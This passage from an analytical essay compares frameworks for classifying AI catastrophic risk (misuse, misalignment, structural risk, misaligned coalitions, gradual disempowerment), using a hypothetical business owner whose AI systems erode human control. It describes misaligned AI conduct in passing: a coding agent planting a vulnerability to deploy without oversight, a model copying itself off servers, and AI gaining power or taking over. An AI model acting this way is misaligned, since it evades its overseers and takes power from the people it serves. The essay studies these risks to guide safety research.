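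The ratings are limited evidence of what people prefer. Each rating covers a whole conversation, users choose whether to give one, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Still, the ratings suggest that a company that trains its assistant to please users in the short term could end up weakening their judgment, and that users wouldn't necessarily complain.

The study supports only part of the Bob case. It makes it more plausible that products can be popular while reducing people's control over their own lives. But Bob foresees the harm, whereas most users who adopted false beliefs showed no sign of recognising them as false. Users who did notice that something had gone wrong tended to dislike it. The study is better evidence that people will adopt such systems without seeing the harm than that they will knowingly accept it. It also concerns personal decisions,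 not the control of an economy.

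## How should researchers describe threats and choose problems?

Grace doesn't discuss which problems researchers should work on, but anyone choosing will face cases like Bob's, in which people and AI systems both contribute to the harm. Since 2020, other researchers have proposed several ways to handle such cases, and Grace has published lists that don't use her three classes.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

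Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AGI. They group risks by the kind of defence each one needs:

- **Misuse.** A user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment.** The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
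- **Mistakes.** The system causes harm through a short run of outputs, without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks.** The harm comes from the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems. Changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls wouldn't have prevented it.

Rohin Shah earlier defended the word "accident" against Krueger, but this scheme doesn't use it. The word "knowingly" is broader here than in ordinary speech. Roughly, a system knows about a harm if the reason for it lies inside the system or its training, even if the system couldn't state that reason. A model that rejects loan applicants because they belong to a minority is misaligned in this sense. If a model jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, it has made a mistake.

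Bob isn't a misuser under these definitions, because he doesn't ask for anything harmful and he uses the product for the purpose its developer presumably sells it for. His AI system fits the definition of misalignment well. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, a coding system learns the goal of getting its changes deployed instead of writing good code. Once people trust it with more permissions, it plants a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without oversight. The systems Grace describes have a similar fault, because their goal is only a stand-in for what the owners want.

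The case also seems structural, since neither Bob's refusal nor a fix to his one system would have prevented the outcome. However, Shah and colleagues later describe structural risks differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and that build up slowly enough for people to counteract them. Bob's disaster is slow, but the AI systems arguably do intend the loss of human control, as a necessary means to their goal, so the case probably isn't structural under this second description.

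The ambiguity matters little, because Shah and colleagues say their scheme is "not a categorization". The areas overlap and don't cover everything. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself off the company's servers, which combines misalignment with misuse. Shah and colleagues expect combining the defences from both areas to work reasonably well in such cases.

For Bob, that would mean combining defences against misalignment with remedies for structural risk. But Shah and colleagues leave structural risks, including the gradual loss of human control, out of their paper's scope because, they explain, these risks often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily supply. A company that followed their approach would therefore work on the goals of Bob's AI system and leave others to deal with the market that led him to buy it. This division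 of labour is sensible if somebody else does work on the structural risks. Shah and colleagues say that technical work needs effective governance beside it.

### Structure as a perspective

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone treat structure mainly as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including misuse and accidents, so they don't have to decide whether a case is structural. Taking this perspective means looking for the incentives behind the harm. Some of the risks they find this way involve no misbehaving AI. For example, AI might help states locate each other's hidden nuclear launchers, which would weaken deterrence and make war more likely.

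If structure is a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking instead how much changing people's incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. In a later comment, the post's author added that failures often come from a mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives, and doubted that it helps to classify each risk by whichever is "mostly" to blame.

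Under this approach, we would ask whether a binding agreement among firms would do more to prevent the disaster in Bob's case than better control over the AI systems' goals, without having to classify the case. This question is harder to answer than whether the case is structural, but the answer would be more useful to someone choosing what to work on.

### Ngo's misaligned coalition

Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk he describes as a provocation, he points out that people now mostly use AI as a tool. As AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to do something by itself. From then on, it will look much like a system that decided to do the same thing on its own. Ngo doubts that we should classify threats by how they begin.

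He also thinks technical work on the two problems has a lot in common. Monitoring what AI systems do requires much of the same infrastructure as monitoring what users ask for. Checking whether a model might suddenly change its behaviour resembles checking whether somebody has planted a hidden trigger in it. *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about small groups using AI to seize power, similarly argues that the threat models for such coups largely carry over to a takeover by AI, and that many defences, such as auditing models for secret loyalties, help against both.

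Ngo argues that the right governance policy depends heavily on who the actor is. People often treat bioweapons as a misuse problem in which terrorists build a weapon using powerful models that companies have released openly, which is a reason to restrict access. But Ngo thinks military programmes probably build most of the worst bioweapons. States will have capable AI whether or not anyone releases it openly, and open models might help everyone else defend themselves. So two misuse threats involving the same weapon may need opposite policies.

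Ngo therefore suggests talking about a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that is trying to grab power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. He argues that we usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge, and he pays more attention to the coalition's size. People who worry about small coalitions tend to fear that AI will be too widely available, while people who worry about large ones tend to fear that it will be too concentrated.

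Ngo's term works better for plots than for markets. Bob and his AI system resemble a coalition in that Grace writes that they chose the outcome together, but Bob isn't trying to grab power, and he buys the system legally. The AI systems do gain power, though perhaps only through lawful contracts and profits. Ngo's definition covers them only if we call the result illegitimate because the people outside the deal never agreed to it.

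### Grace's later lists

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is a blog version of a wiki page that Grace wrote in 2024 with Nathan Young and Josh Hart. It lists arguments instead of types of disaster. One argument concerns competent AI agents whose goals conflict with human welfare. Another, "human non-alignment", is that people who agree on what is good in today's world might choose very different futures if AI gave them much more power. The wiki page, AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, gives the example of a utilitarian who fills the world with pleasure-producing machines, a deep ecologist who returns it to nature, and a Christian who builds magnificent churches. Each might consider the other futures a radical loss, although none of the three people is malicious.

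Several of the ten arguments apply to Bob's case. His AI system has the wrong goals, competition pushes him to buy it, and he leaves decisions to something more competent than he is. On the last point, the wiki page compares humans to a child monarch, who has official power but struggles to act in his own interests because his advisers are so much more capable. Human non-alignment fits Bob less well, because he has no grand vision to impose on the world and gives up the future for a fairly ordinary benefit.

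The overlap is deliberate, since AI Impacts warns that the arguments often don't describe independent scenarios. One reader of the blog version complained that a taxonomy is only valid if people can use it, and asked how the remedies differ between types. This is a fair criticism of the list as a guide to action, which is what Shah and colleagues designed their areas to be. The list is more useful for checking whether a scenario has a cause that its author missed.

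Grace (2026), in *AI*, a blog post from April, argues that AI will make useful thinking, or "cognitive labor", cheap and plentiful. Until now, every person has had one brain's worth of it, and most people keep some for their own purposes, such as following politics or negotiating. AI could give far more of it to whoever controls the AI systems. Companies are also building what Grace calls "new guys", AI agents with goals of their own, and nobody knows very well what they value.

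Grace thinks probably none of these changes would threaten extinction by itself. The danger comes from getting them all at once, because most of the new cognitive labour may end up with agents whose values don't favour a long human future. In these terms, Bob wants to buy cognitive labour but also gets a new agent. Grace notes that tools can do useful thinking without any agenda, but she expects agents to be much more economically valuable. If she is right, Bob would have a reason to choose an agent over a tool despite the greater risk.

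### Why keep the two problems apart?

Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse from misalignment because bad human actors and bad AI actors need different defences. To stop a malicious user, a company can train its model to refuse harmful requests, limit dangerous capabilities to vetted customers and protect the model from theft. If the model itself is the adversary, the company needs better oversight during training, and should restrict and monitor the model as it would an untrusted insider. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also matches remedies to intent. Its measures against intentional harm include customer checks, and those against unintentional harm include better accountability and the study of past failures.

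Ngo is right that some defences, such as monitoring, help against both misuse and misalignment. But checking customers' backgrounds does nothing about a model with bad goals, so anyone planning defences still needs to know which problem each one addresses. They can do this without assigning each disaster to only one class. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has one variable for the degree of misalignment and another for the severity of human misuse, which allows for scenarios where both are high.

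Some researchers still use exclusive classes. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) counts harmful behaviour as misuse if the situation is malicious or someone has tampered with the AI agent. If the situation is harmless, the behaviour counts as malfunction when the agent is unreliable and as misalignment when it is reliable. This makes sense for the paper's experiments, which test how agents behave when nobody is provoking them. But Bob's request is harmless and his system works, so his case would count as pure misalignment, and the description would leave out his own choice.

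Even if misalignment and misuse need different defences, researchers can't always work on them separately. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Someone who can't steer a powerful AI system can't rely on it to carry out a long plan, such as setting up a dictatorship. Alignment techniques remove this obstacle by making AI more predictable and useful.

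Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two families of techniques. One trains a model on feedback about which of its answers are better. The other changes the model's internal activity directly, for example to make it more honest. Companies use feedback training partly to make models refuse dangerous requests, which could reduce misuse, but a little further training can undo the refusals. People can also use the same methods to give a model almost any goal. The company's designers could do this, as could a government that coerces them or thieves who steal the model. Corrigibility, which means people can correct a system from outside, has a similar drawback, because whoever can correct the system can also repurpose it.

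Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think this trade-off is inevitable. Work on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs, may avoid it. Many governance measures should reduce both risks, such as slowing a race between companies or requiring outside experts to assess a system before its release. They admit that they examine only a few techniques and that the question is speculative. They add that alignment could still be worth pursuing even if it always made misuse more likely, depending on how large the two effects are.

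Unlike Bob, the people they worry about want to dominate others. But his case may involve a similar trade-off. A business-strategy AI that reliably does what its owner wants is a better product, so progress on alignment would probably lead more people to buy one.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose firms adopt these systems widely with probability 0.8, and the systems are then misaligned with probability 0.5. If the loss of the future requires both, as in Grace's story, the risk is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Halving either probability reduces the risk to 0.20, so a researcher should work on whichever is easier to halve.

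According to the argument about gradual disempowerment, even loyal systems can lose the future when they compete with each other. Suppose this happens with probability 0.3. The risk becomes 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.52, and the two remedies are no longer equally good.

| Change | Risk if both causes are necessary | Risk if loyal systems can also lose the future |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.40 | 0.52 |
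| Halve misalignment | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Halve adoption | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Eliminate misalignment | 0 | 0.24 |
| Halve misalignment, but adoption rises to 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

In the last column, halving adoption lowers the risk by 0.26, while halving misalignment lowers it by only 0.14, because both routes to disaster require adoption but only one requires misalignment. Even perfect alignment would leave a risk of 0.24. If better-aligned systems sell better and adoption rises from 0.8 to 0.9, as in the bottom row, about a third of the benefit of the alignment work disappears.

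These figures aren't enough to decide what to work on, because halving adoption could be much harder. It would mean giving up many of the technology's benefits, and people like Bob would resist.

The value of one kind of work can also depend on progress in another. Suppose better rules for competing systems halve the 0.3. This would lower the risk by 0.06 at present, but by 0.12 if researchers had already eliminated misalignment. So work on competition becomes more useful as alignment research progresses.

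The example treats adoption as all or nothing, and nobody has reliable estimates of any of the three probabilities. But it can help show where researchers disagree. Two people who argue about whether alignment or governance matters more may agree on how likely misalignment is and disagree mainly about what loyal systems would do to each other.

### A procedure for writing a threat model

Grace doesn't offer a method for describing threats or choosing problems, but the way she handles Bob's case suggests one. The following steps are an inference from her post:

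1. List the actors, including those who merely allow the outcome.
2. For each actor, write down what they want, what they foresee and what they could do instead.
3. Find whose change would stop the outcome, alone or together with others.
4. Ask who is already working on that change.

The table applies the first three steps to Bob's case. The rows for the makers and lawmakers are partly guesswork.

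| Actor | Wants | Foresees | Could instead | Would this stop the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | A thriving business | AI control within several hundred years | Refuse to buy | Not by himself |
| Other owners | Thriving businesses | Probably varies | Sign a binding ban | Yes, if nearly all of them sign |
| AI systems | Certain businesses to succeed nominally | Unknown | Serve their owners, if they had different goals | Yes for Grace's ending, but loyal systems might still compete |
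| Makers | Presumably sales | Unknown | Sell tools without goals of their own | Only if their competitors do too |
| Lawmakers | Unknown | Unknown | Take the decision away from Bob | Yes, if other countries follow |

For the fourth step, Shah and colleagues work on the AI systems' goals and leave agreements between firms or countries to others. A researcher who finds that few people work on such agreements might reasonably choose to work on them, even if she thinks misalignment is the more likely problem.

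The procedure takes little time to try. In June 2025, a writer on an AI safety forum realised that after four years of following the subject, they couldn't say what the concrete threats were. In about ten minutes, they made an unstructured list that included misaligned agents, economic disruption, misuse and a world war. By June 2026, they had arranged the threats along two axes: whether the threat comes from humans or from AI, and whether control lies with a single agent or with many.

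By using the axes, the writer found gaps in the list, such as races between AI companies and harm from many interacting AI systems, and decided to divide misuse by actor, for much the same reason as Ngo. Other people had already described all of these threats, so the exercise found nothing new to the field. Bob's case would fall near the middle of the first axis, because he and the AI systems both contribute, and towards the "many agents" end of the second.
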